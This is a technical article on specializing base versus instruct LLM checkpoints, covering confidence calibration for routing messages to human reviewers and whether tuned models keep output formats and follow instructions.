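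## Whose confidence can be trusted after specialization?

A model's probabilities may indicate uncertainty even if it never writes "I don't know." A company that sorts incoming messages can use these probabilities to let the model handle the clear cases and pass the rest to people. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 answers a calibrated model gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. Base checkpoints are usually better calibrated than instruct checkpoints, but the deployer's own training can remove much of this advantage.

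### Measuring the mismatch

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total, and accₘ and confₘ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9 and gets 45 right, then gives 40 at confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right. Accuracy in the first bin is 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. Accuracy in the second is 0.6, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

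A model's confidence can have a low ECE and still be useless for finding errors. This model got 69 of 100 answers right, so if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.69, its ECE would be zero and nobody could tell which answers to check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that ECE also depends on an arbitrary choice of bins, and describes an alternative, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). To measure only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

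Deployers can also measure a model's confidence in several ways. For a classifier, the simplest measure is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. In longer answers, token probabilities mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording, because the probability is split between phrasings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". To avoid this, the deployer can sample 50 answers to the same question, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence, though this takes 50 times the compute. The deployer can also ask the model how sure it is, as a percentage or in words.

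### Why next-word training favours calibration

Suppose a model gives its answers a probability of 0.7 on questions where it is right 60% of the time. Its average loss, taking only right and wrong into account, is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered the probability to 0.6, the loss would fall to 0.673, the lowest possible value. Next-word training therefore rewards a model for correcting its overconfidence.

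*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then argue, partly by conjecture, that a model should learn any such adjustment during pretraining if it is easy to learn, and that it is easy if the model can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

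Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward pushes a model towards certainty, even when the right answer is uncertain. If one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, a model that gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always gives the first answer gets 0.6. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this kind of training raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Developers can change the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), for example, adds a term for how well the model's stated confidence matches the outcome.

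*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains that preference training has a similar problem. For any given pair of answers, the DPO loss keeps falling as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so nothing stops the model at the right probability.

### The two checkpoints before tuning

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made it widely known that post-training can make a model's confidence less reliable. In the report's charts, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but that match was largely gone afterward.

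Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on base and instruct models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They put five worked examples in each prompt, sampled 50 answers per question, and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed in meaning. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest ones. Many of the instruct models were overconfident.

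Reasoning before the answer worsened calibration in mathematics even for base models, as the theory predicts, because a model can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it. The base models became underconfident: on school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it might appear in only 30 of the 50 samples, which counts as a confidence of 0.6.

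*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) has the best comparison of token probabilities. It tests six pairs of base and instruct models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, running the instruct models both with and without the chat template. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE), calculated from the probabilities of all four options, so its values are best compared with each other.

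| Model | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With the template, the instruct models were about 5 points more accurate on average than the base models, but they were worse calibrated in every pair. Most of the loss of calibration also appeared without the template, so that part comes from the weights.

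It's less clear which stage of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested a Mistral 7B series in which the SFT checkpoint was still fairly well calibrated but the DPO checkpoint was not. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used medical exam questions to test checkpoints that Ai2 had post-trained from Llama 3.1 8B. ECE was 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after reinforcement learning. The slightly older Llama 3 8B base had an ECE of 0.095 on the same questions, so SFT probably did some damage as well, even though it uses the same loss as pretraining. That loss favours calibration only on text like the training data, and general instruction data contain few medical exams.

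Asking models to state their confidence gives inconsistent results. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, ECE was 0.45 for the Qwen3 4B base and 0.65 for its instruct version, far worse than with token probabilities. But they asked about each of the four options in turn, which penalizes a model that tends to approve whatever it is shown. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of models as content moderators, found instead that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for every model.

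Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that instruct models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it came from the user. The difference averaged 16 percentage points when the researchers read the probability of "true" and 27 points when the model chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". Putting the answer in the user's message before asking for confidence lowered ECE by 0.10 and 0.26 respectively, without training.

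### How task training creates overconfidence

Suppose an insurer's messages of a certain kind concern billing 70% of the time and fraud 30% of the time, and nothing in the text tells them apart. Each training message still has a single label. On the first pass, the model does best by giving "billing" a probability of about 0.7. After several passes it can recognise individual messages, and it lowers its loss by moving towards certainty on each. The loss on a billing message is 0.36 at a probability of 0.7 and 0.01 at 0.99. Once the model gets all the training messages right, it can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident. It then gives new messages the same high confidence, though they are just as ambiguous. This mechanism is the same whether training began from a base or an instruct checkpoint.

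*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the result for Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained separately on five tasks with LoRA. The last two columns show ECE after two repairs, which the next part explains.

| Task | Training examples | Accuracy | ECE | With temperature scaling | With selective label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small set | 580 | 78.0% | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.089 |
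| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.4% | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.048 |
| Winogrande, medium set | 2,258 | 84.5% | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.041 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8% | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1% | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.020 |

In every row, the ECE is close to the share of wrong answers. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was between 96% and nearly 100%, and a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have accepted almost every answer. In the two Winogrande rows, more data seems to have lowered ECE by raising accuracy, because average confidence was about 99% in both.

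The overconfidence came mainly from questions the model could already answer. When Wang and colleagues trained on these alone, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. With questions the model couldn't answer, accuracy and confidence rose together. This conflicts with the evidence on factual knowledge, where the harm came from unknown facts. Removing familiar questions isn't a reliable fix, since dropping a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

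SFT can also improve an instruct model's calibration. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks together and lowered its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, so the model also got better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data made its confidence less reliable. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also reports extreme overconfidence after reinforcement learning. But Xie and colleagues' training data, unlike an ordinary task dataset, included the question they later used to measure confidence on open-ended tasks ("Is this answer correct?"), so the model had practised part of the test.

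The experiment also supports the idea that direct tuning lowers an instruct model's accuracy when the training answers are worse than the model's own. Training on the original GSM8K solutions reduced the model's score from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on its own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

There is less evidence from base checkpoints, and it is older. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023), the LLaMA 13B base model, given examples in the prompt, was well calibrated on commonsense questions but often wrong. LoRA training made it more accurate but overconfident in its mistakes. Repeated passes over the training data may harm calibration less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that extra epochs of instruction tuning visibly worsened calibration with full fine-tuning and hardly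 changed it with LoRA. However, *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) found no significant difference in calibration between the two methods on hate-speech classification, and LoRA's predictions tended to cluster near 0 and 1.

Task training can only slightly improve the calibration of a base checkpoint that starts with an ECE of 0.05, but it could make it much worse. An instruct checkpoint that starts at 0.2 may well improve. The two could end up with similar ECEs, but no study seems to have trained both on the same dataset and reported the ECE of each.

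How well confidence ranks answers is just as hard to predict. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 216 combinations of six models, three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics) and 12 ways of computing confidence. After SFT, the ranking got worse in 112 combinations and better in 104, and it could change a lot from one epoch to the next. A deployer who picks the epoch with the best accuracy may therefore get a poor ranking.

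### Repairs that need labelled data

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores, called logits, by a number τ before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

With logits of 4 for "billing" and 1 for "fraud", the model gives "billing" a probability of 0.95. Dividing both logits by a temperature τ = 2 lowers that probability to 0.82. Changing τ never changes the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. The deployer picks the τ with the lowest loss on labelled examples that the model has not trained on.

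Temperature scaling sometimes works very well. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.17 to 0.02 on trivia questions and from 0.53 to 0.09 on SQuAD, a harder set. In Wang and colleagues' experiments it removed at most a quarter of the error, which is surprisingly little for a temperature fitted on the same task. It also carried over poorly to other subjects. A temperature fitted on OpenBookQA lowered ECE on psychology questions only from 0.234 to 0.213. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tried a similar correction on 33 checkpoints of a small decision model. The correction helped 21 of them on a test set it had not been fitted on.

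Other fixes change the training. The last column of the table above comes from label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct label a little below 1. Wang and colleagues applied it only to examples the model already handled well, which they identified by their low loss, and accuracy did not fall. They used 80 to 1,000 training examples to set the loss cut-off.

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose calibration-aware fine-tuning for instruct models that are already overconfident. They trained four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and tested them on other questions from the same three collections.

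| ECE | As released | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points, and win rates on open-ended requests stayed about the same. On ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data, the method clearly beat temperature scaling for OLMo and Mistral, but not for Tülu or Vicuna.

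Despite its name, this version is ordinary SFT on the answer letter. Xiao and colleagues found that adding an explicit penalty for miscalibration made little difference to it. Their five passes over the data could have caused overconfidence, but they used a learning rate of 0.000005, a tenth of the lowest rate Wu and colleagues tried for direct tuning. How far training moves the weights probably matters more than the number of passes. A deployer who has to tune an instruct model could get much of this benefit by using a low learning rate and stopping early.

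A second version also trains on the question text and does use the penalty. It raised Tülu's accuracy from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.09. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, so most of the gain was specific to the collections it had trained on.

### The base as a calibrator

Luo and colleagues use the paired base model to correct an instruct model's confidence. Their method, DACA, runs both models on unlabelled questions and picks the temperature that brings the instruct model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

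This goes wrong when the two models choose different answers. Suppose that on a four-option question the instruct model picks B, while the base picks A and gives B a probability of only 0.15. That low probability is weak evidence of how often the instruct model is right, but getting as close as possible to 0.15 would require flattening the instruct model's probabilities completely. Luo and colleagues prove that the best τ for such a question is infinite whenever the base gives the instruct model's choice less than an equal share of the probability, here 0.25. DACA therefore uses only questions where the two models agree. Their accuracy on those questions is identical, so a calibrated base's confidence is the right target. These questions are probably easier than average, so the temperature may still be a little low for the others.

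On MMLU, DACA cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemma 3 12B Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly lower than the 0.097 achieved by temperature scaling with a small labelled set for each subject. DACA can also use a different model's base as the reference. With the Gemma 3 12B base, it cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

BaseCal, Tan and colleagues' method, estimates confidence in free-form answers. The instruct model writes the answer, the base model assigns each token a probability, and the average of these probabilities is the confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.03 on trivia, but only from 0.45 to 0.25 on Natural Questions (real search queries) and from 0.53 to 0.30 on SQuAD. Temperature scaling with labeled data did much better on the last two. BaseCal also needs a second model in memory and another pass over every answer. A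 variant that needs less compute learns a linear map from the instruct model's last layer to the base model's, but it improves ECE less.

Neither team tested a specialized instruct model. If an insurer's categories are internal codes such as "R4", the untuned base can't usefully predict them and will often disagree with the tuned model, which leaves DACA few questions it can use. The base is a better reference for jobs that rely on general knowledge, such as sorting news by topic. For those jobs, a released base checkpoint is worth having even if the deployer ships the instruct model.

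### Passing uncertain cases to people

Suppose the insurer loses €20 on every misrouted message and pays €2 to have a person check one. If people make no mistakes, a check is worth paying for when the chance of an error is above 10%, so the system should send a person every message with confidence below 0.9. Say 6,000 messages a month score above that threshold, with an average confidence of 0.95. A calibrated model misroutes 300 of them, which costs €6,000, half the price of checking them all. An overconfident model that is right only 80% of the time misroutes 1,200, which costs €24,000, so the insurer would do better to have people check every message.

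Calibration matters less if the insurer has staff for 2,000 messages and sends them the 2,000 least certain ones, because only the ranking determines which messages they review. With two categories, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking, so even a much better ECE wouldn't prevent any errors. Luo and colleagues report higher accuracy above every fixed threshold after their correction, but part of that gain must come from fewer predictions clearing the threshold.

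A confidence threshold that suits one model can be useless for another. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), a study of classroom transcripts, GPT-4o never stated a confidence above 0.9, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have sent every case to a person. An overall expected calibration error (ECE) can also hide a failure in one category. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest overall ECE but missed more harmful items than any other moderator in the study.

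The insurer can set its threshold by counting errors on labelled messages from real use, whichever checkpoint it started from. If the error rate among accepted messages is about 10%, a sample of 300 such messages measures it to within about 3.4 percentage points. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) supports checking confidence against real data, because the small classifier it describes stayed overconfident however many training examples it had. A second classifier can also help. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) uses agreement between different predictors as its confidence signal, and found that simple linear classifiers remained competitive with prompted language models on IT tickets.

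The choice of checkpoint matters most when there is almost no labeled data, for instance in the first weeks of a new service. A base model with a few examples in its prompt, answering directly with a label, will probably give better-calibrated probabilities than an instruct model. It may also be less accurate, in which case it will send more messages to people for review.

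## Does the specialized model keep to formats and instructions?

A system that sorts messages usually passes the model's answer to another program, which needs it in a fixed format. Fine-tuning can teach either a base or an instruct checkpoint to use one such format. After fine-tuning, the base checkpoint is more likely to keep generating text after its answer, while the instruct checkpoint loses some of its ability to follow instructions that weren't in the task data.

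### One ticket, token by token

Suppose a company wants support tickets turned into JSON, a text format that programs can read. A customer writes, "The router has had no power since Monday and I work from home." The model should return

{"product": "router", "fault": "no power", "urgent": true}

A chat template joins the instruction and the ticket into one sequence of tokens. In ChatML, the most widely used template according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), every message starts with an opening marker and the speaker's role, and finishes with an end-of-turn marker. Each marker is a single token. After the ticket, the template adds another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model writes from there.

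| Tokens | Who supplies them in use | In the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Markers and roles around the instruction and ticket | Template | No |
| The instruction and the ticket | Deployer and customer | No |
| The marker and role that open the answer | Template | No |
| The JSON | Model | Yes |
| The end-of-turn marker after the JSON | Model | Yes |

Written over the whole sequence z₁, …, z_T, the SFT loss is

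L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ log p_θ(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

where the mask mₜ is 1 for tokens in the last two rows of the table and 0 for the rest. The final row is easy to lose. If the model gives the end-of-turn marker a probability of 0.02 after the closing brace, that token adds 3.9 to the loss, and training soon raises the probability. If the mask leaves the marker out, nothing in the data teaches the model to stop.

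Training software builds the mask from the template. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library says the template must contain keywords around the assistant's text, which the library adds for well-known families such as Qwen3. But in a forum thread called *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, a user could not restrict the loss to answers for Qwen3.5-4B-Base because the library treated it as a model for both images and text.

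Padding can cause a similar fault. The software adds padding tokens to short examples so that all examples in a batch have the same length, and it ignores those tokens in the loss. If padding and the end marker are the same token, the software may ignore the real end marker too. Hugging Face warns that the model may then not learn to predict the end marker.

### Why a tuned base may not stop

According to Qwen's documentation, its base models have not learned the predefined chat template. The template's markers may already be in the vocabulary, but pretraining may have changed their embeddings little or not at all. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models whose chat markers kept their random initial embeddings until midtraining. The smaller model then learned the markers without trouble. In the larger one, their mismatch with ordinary tokens caused gradient spikes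 and left parts of the network inactive.

LoRA can make this worse. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activations by that token's row of weights in the output layer. LoRA usually adapts the layers inside the network and freezes these rows. If the end marker's row is still random, the adapter has to shift the activations towards an arbitrary direction to raise the marker's score. If the row is all zeros, the marker's score is always zero, so the model can stop only by pushing the scores of all other tokens well below zero. The model will probably write correct JSON and then continue with an invented ticket instead of stopping.

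One remedy, suggested in a reply in *Can the base model use the template of the chat model?*, a discussion among users of a fine-tuning tool, is to train the markers' rows along with the adapter. In a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the full table has about 614 million numbers, and the rows for three markers account for only 12,288 of them. The Laguna developers started each marker at the average of the ordinary tokens that spell its name, then trained only the input embeddings and output layer for 100 steps before training the whole network.

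A simpler remedy is to avoid special markers and write "Question:" and "Answer:" in plain text, with the ordinary end-of-document token after the answer. The base model has seen all of these in pretraining. *Broken Tokens?* (2025), a study of text split into tokens in unusual ways, reports tuning the Llama 3.2 1B base with this format. The plain labels worked about as well as a chat template. Without labels, the model's output became incoherent and its score on a spelling test fell from 0.79 to 0.07. Separating the request from the answer evidently matters more than which marker is used.

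The serving software must also be set to stop at the token that ends an answer. Hugging Face gives the example of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the deployer has to change the default end token to match the chat template. Otherwise, the model can produce the right end token and the software will keep generating.

An untuned base model should also be tested with a plain prompt. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes a base model that scored badly with a chat template because it had never learned the template. The researchers used a plain prompt for their main comparison, since the low score would have exaggerated the benefit of their method.

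### Serving the template that training used

By contrast, developers train an instruct checkpoint to answer after particular markers, which the chat template supplies. Without them, it may behave more like a model continuing a document. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), whose method loads facts into a model's memory before it answers, leaving out the template lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 59.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 61.5% to 56.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Building the template in two separate pieces lowered Llama's accuracy by another 1.5 points, because the software inserted the start-of-text marker twice.

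Two other tests of models without task tuning found the reverse. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that the chat template lowered mathematics accuracy on all six models tested. In *CaLLM* (2026), Gemma 3 averaged 0.31 on one group of eight tasks with a plain instruction format and 0.21 with its own template, though the two formats were about equal on a second group. The developer's template is therefore not always the best one for a task. After tuning, matching the served prompts to the training examples probably matters more than using the developer's template.

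Software can change the training examples without warning, so this match needs careful checking. *Edge-Deployable LLM Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU for Telecom Network Troubleshooting* (2026) describes a template that removed all the reasoning from the training answers, so the model never trained on that reasoning. A deployer can catch such errors by turning one processed training example back into text, marking which tokens count in the loss, and comparing its prompt token by token with a live request.

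### Perfect JSON and an ignored request

A model can keep to the trained format and still fail to follow instructions. Suppose the company later asks for a "language" field in place of "urgent". If all 5,000 training examples asked for the same three fields, the right answer never depended on the instruction. A model that ignored the instruction could reach the same loss as one that used it, so training did not favour using it.

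In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained three instruct models on 40,000 meal descriptions to estimate nutrients and return them as JSON. The prompt also included instructions to explain the estimate in the language of the description, and to say so if the input wasn't food. Neither instruction changed a training answer, because every description was in English and about food.

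After ten passes over the training data, the share of non-English descriptions that got an explanation in the right language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. The share of non-food inputs that the models recognised fell from 98.8% to 22.6%, and one model gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!" Tang and colleagues counted these failures by searching for phrases such as "contributes about", so the percentages are approximate, but that can't explain such large drops.

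The obvious remedy is to include training examples where the correct output depends on the instruction. Some tickets could come with a different list of fields and matching JSON, and some inputs could be blank or off-topic. Such examples are even more necessary when starting from a base model. An instruct model may keep some of its general ability to follow instructions, but a base model tuned on one fixed prompt has had little chance to acquire it.

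### Ten wordings of one instruction

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured how rewording a request, a milder change than asking for something new, affects instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi trained each model with LoRA on 10,000 query-passage pairs under one fixed instruction, then tested it with ten other wordings.

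The short training instruction asked whether the passage answers the query. The long one added a strict definition of relevance and excluded passages that only share the topic. In the table, the score is nDCG@10 multiplied by 100, which is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. Instruction sensitivity is the standard deviation of that score across the ten wordings.

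| Qwen3 size | Measure | As released | Trained with short instruction | Trained with long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Average score | 37.4 | 52.4 | 50.1 |
| 1.7B | Sensitivity | 9.05 | 2.65 | 2.99 |
| 4B | Average score | 63.8 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| 4B | Sensitivity | 3.32 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| 8B | Average score | 71.0 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| 8B | Sensitivity | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.89 |

Training made the two smaller models' scores vary much less across wordings, mainly by raising scores for the wordings that had worked worst. On the worst wording, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20.0 to 48.0 after training with the short instruction.

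At 8 billion parameters, neither training instruction changed sensitivity by a statistically clear amount, but the difference between the two was clear (1.03 points, 95% interval 0.21 to 1.73). A third instruction, also stricter than the short one, gave almost the same difference. After training with the long instruction, the model scored 69.0 on the briefest test wording, slightly below its score of 70.2 before training. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern, though not clearly, and Mistral 7B did not.

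The short instruction may have had an advantage in this test. In both of the test wordings that Choi prints in full, the model must judge whether the passage answers the query, as in the short instruction, so a model trained on the stricter definition faced a larger change from its training instruction. Choi also mentions PAFT, an earlier method that varies the instruction during training so that the model depends less on any one wording. All ten wordings called for the same judgement with the same two labels, so the test didn't measure how well a model handles requests for a different field.

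### How many passes before other instructions suffer

The most useful evidence on this comes from real customer tasks. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tuned models for four customers of Baseten, their employer. For each task, a model drafted the training answers and revised them until they passed an evaluation agreed with the customer. The token counts below are averages for Qwen3.

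| Task | What the evaluation measures | Input tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Whether the answer follows instructions | 5,513 | 167 |
| Leasing | Whether it avoids critical errors | 8,974 | 219 |
| Security | Overlap with the correct findings (F1) | 12,959 | 998 |
| Docs | Quality of the writing and markup | 20,084 | 3,019 |

Only the answers counted in the loss. In the support data, this left out about 97% of the text.

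O'Neill and colleagues call their starting points base models, but they were probably instruction-tuned. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 on IFEval, close to the score Lin and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and more than double the one they report for its base model. Three of the models have "Instruct" in their names, and in Qwen's naming scheme a Qwen3 model without a suffix is post-trained. The results therefore show what is lost when fine-tuning starts from an instruct model, but they don't compare that with starting from a base model.

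The first experiments trained nine models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples for one epoch (one pass over the data). The best learning rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every size and in both the Qwen and Llama families, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. At three times the best LoRA rate, many runs became unstable, and Llama 3.1 8B often ended up worse than before training. In all six comparisons at 0.001, lowering the rate during the run worked better than keeping it constant. The same settings also worked on models with up to 235 billion parameters that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network is used for each token.

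Full fine-tuning reached a loss at least as low as LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training 3% to 13% as many weights. Raising the LoRA rank helped up to about 64 and very little beyond that. Adding fresh examples helped more than changing any of these settings. Increasing the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss by about 20% on leasing and 8% on security, and the gain was similar for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

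O'Neill and colleagues trained models in separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. Loss on held-out examples reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Scores on the customers' evaluations did not fall, and some kept rising up to eight epochs. A model that keeps giving the right answers while its loss rises is probably becoming overconfident, as in the calibration experiments. The evaluations are not fully independent evidence, however, because the training answers had been revised to pass them.

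General instruction-following, as measured by IFEval, did get worse with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, method and task. The largest drop was with full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the support task, from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. The lower score is about the same as that of Lin and colleagues' Llama base model before any tuning. In a follow-up with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, going from one to four epochs lowered IFEval in ten of twelve cases, by 0.15 on average, though each score was based on only 50 prompts.

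No number of epochs avoided the loss in these results. O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of it to fine-tuning itself, and find that epochs after the second increase it with little gain on the task. LoRA caused about as much loss as full fine-tuning. Training on one customer's task also lowered scores on all the other customers' tasks, by between 0.05 and 0.44, which is the closest these experiments come to testing a tuned model on something new.

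The learning rate is probably part of the cause. O'Neill and colleagues chose 0.001 because it gave the lowest task loss, but it is 20 times the lowest rate Wu and colleagues tried when direct tuning damaged their instruct models. In one eight-epoch run, IFEval was 0.15 with a constant rate and 0.39 with a decaying one, though task loss was almost the same. The choice of optimizer also affected IFEval. After one epoch of full fine-tuning, Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, matched the usual AdamW on the tasks and scored 0.09 higher on IFEval on average. Deployers who expect instructions to change should include IFEval or a similar test when choosing these settings.

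### Letting the original model write the answer

Tang and colleagues repair the tuned model's answers at inference, without changing the model. In their method, SFT-as-context, the tuned model first drafts an answer to the request. The original instruct model then receives the request and the draft, with an instruction to keep the draft unless it contains a definite error or breaks an explicit requirement. The user gets the instruct model's reply. They tested 19 pairs of models, all starting from an instruct checkpoint.

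| Measure | Original | Tuned | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, coding models | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Nutrient error, English meals (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Nutrient error, other languages (lower is better) | 85.6 | 59.6 | 63.6 |
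| Explanation in the right language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Non-food input recognised | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

The method kept most of the gains from tuning and restored most of what tuning had removed. A second attempt alone can't explain this, because when the original model reviewed its own draft, its error on English meals was 36.6, slightly worse than without the review.

SFT-as-context also did better than sending each request to the model best suited to it. On mathematics problems with extra formatting rules, the original model both solved the problem and followed the rules 21.1% of the time, and the tuned model did so 15.1% of the time. Always picking the better of their two answers would have reached 27.2%. SFT-as-context reached 30.7% because it could take the solution from one model and use the other to fix its format. Small reviewers were less reliable. A 7-billion-parameter model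 often returned just the final number and dropped the required words or highlighting.

Tang and colleagues call the overhead of the review modest, which is true for long reasoning. On AIME, the tuned model wrote about 13,800 tokens and the reviewer about 700. For English meals, the first answer took 415 tokens and the review 823, about three times as much text in total as the tuned model alone. Turning tickets into JSON is closer to the second case. The deployer also needs both models available, though if the tuned model was trained with LoRA, they can share one copy of the weights, with the adapter switched off for the review. Weight transfer, which left IFEval scores roughly intact, and on-policy distillation add no such overhead to each request.

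The method does little to restore lost refusals. Tang and colleagues took models that other people had deliberately altered to stop refusing, and had the original models review the altered models' drafts. Harmful answers made up 17.4% of replies from the original models, 71.1% from the altered models and 62.3% after review. The reviewer is told to keep a draft unless it is wrong, so it has little reason to change a correct answer to a dangerous question.

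The method doesn't require the draft to come from a model tuned from an instruct checkpoint, or even from one related to the model that uses the draft. Drafts from a tuned Qwen3-4B cut the error of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on English meals from 17.4 to 14.1, lower than either model's error alone. Tang and colleagues did not test a tuned base model, but one could presumably supply drafts too, which would let a deployer start from a base without teaching it general instruction-following.

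### What a grammar can enforce

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of an answer without any training. The deployer supplies a grammar or a list of permitted fields and values. At each step, the software finds the set A of tokens that could still lead to a valid answer, removes all the others, and rescales the probabilities:

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ_{u∈A} p(u) for each token v in A

After the final closing brace, the model can only generate the end token. The answer is therefore valid JSON with the right keys and types, unless it reaches the length limit first.

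The values can still be wrong. Suppose the grammar allows only "low" or "high" for urgency, and the ticket doesn't indicate which. The model might put 0.96 of its probability on ways of saying "not stated", 0.03 on "low" and 0.01 on "high". After rescaling, "low" has a probability of 0.75, and the next program receives a guess that looks fairly confident. A grammar that requires every answer to begin with a brace also blocks an ordinary refusal or "I don't know". The deployer has to add a value such as "unknown" or a field for declined requests to cover these cases.

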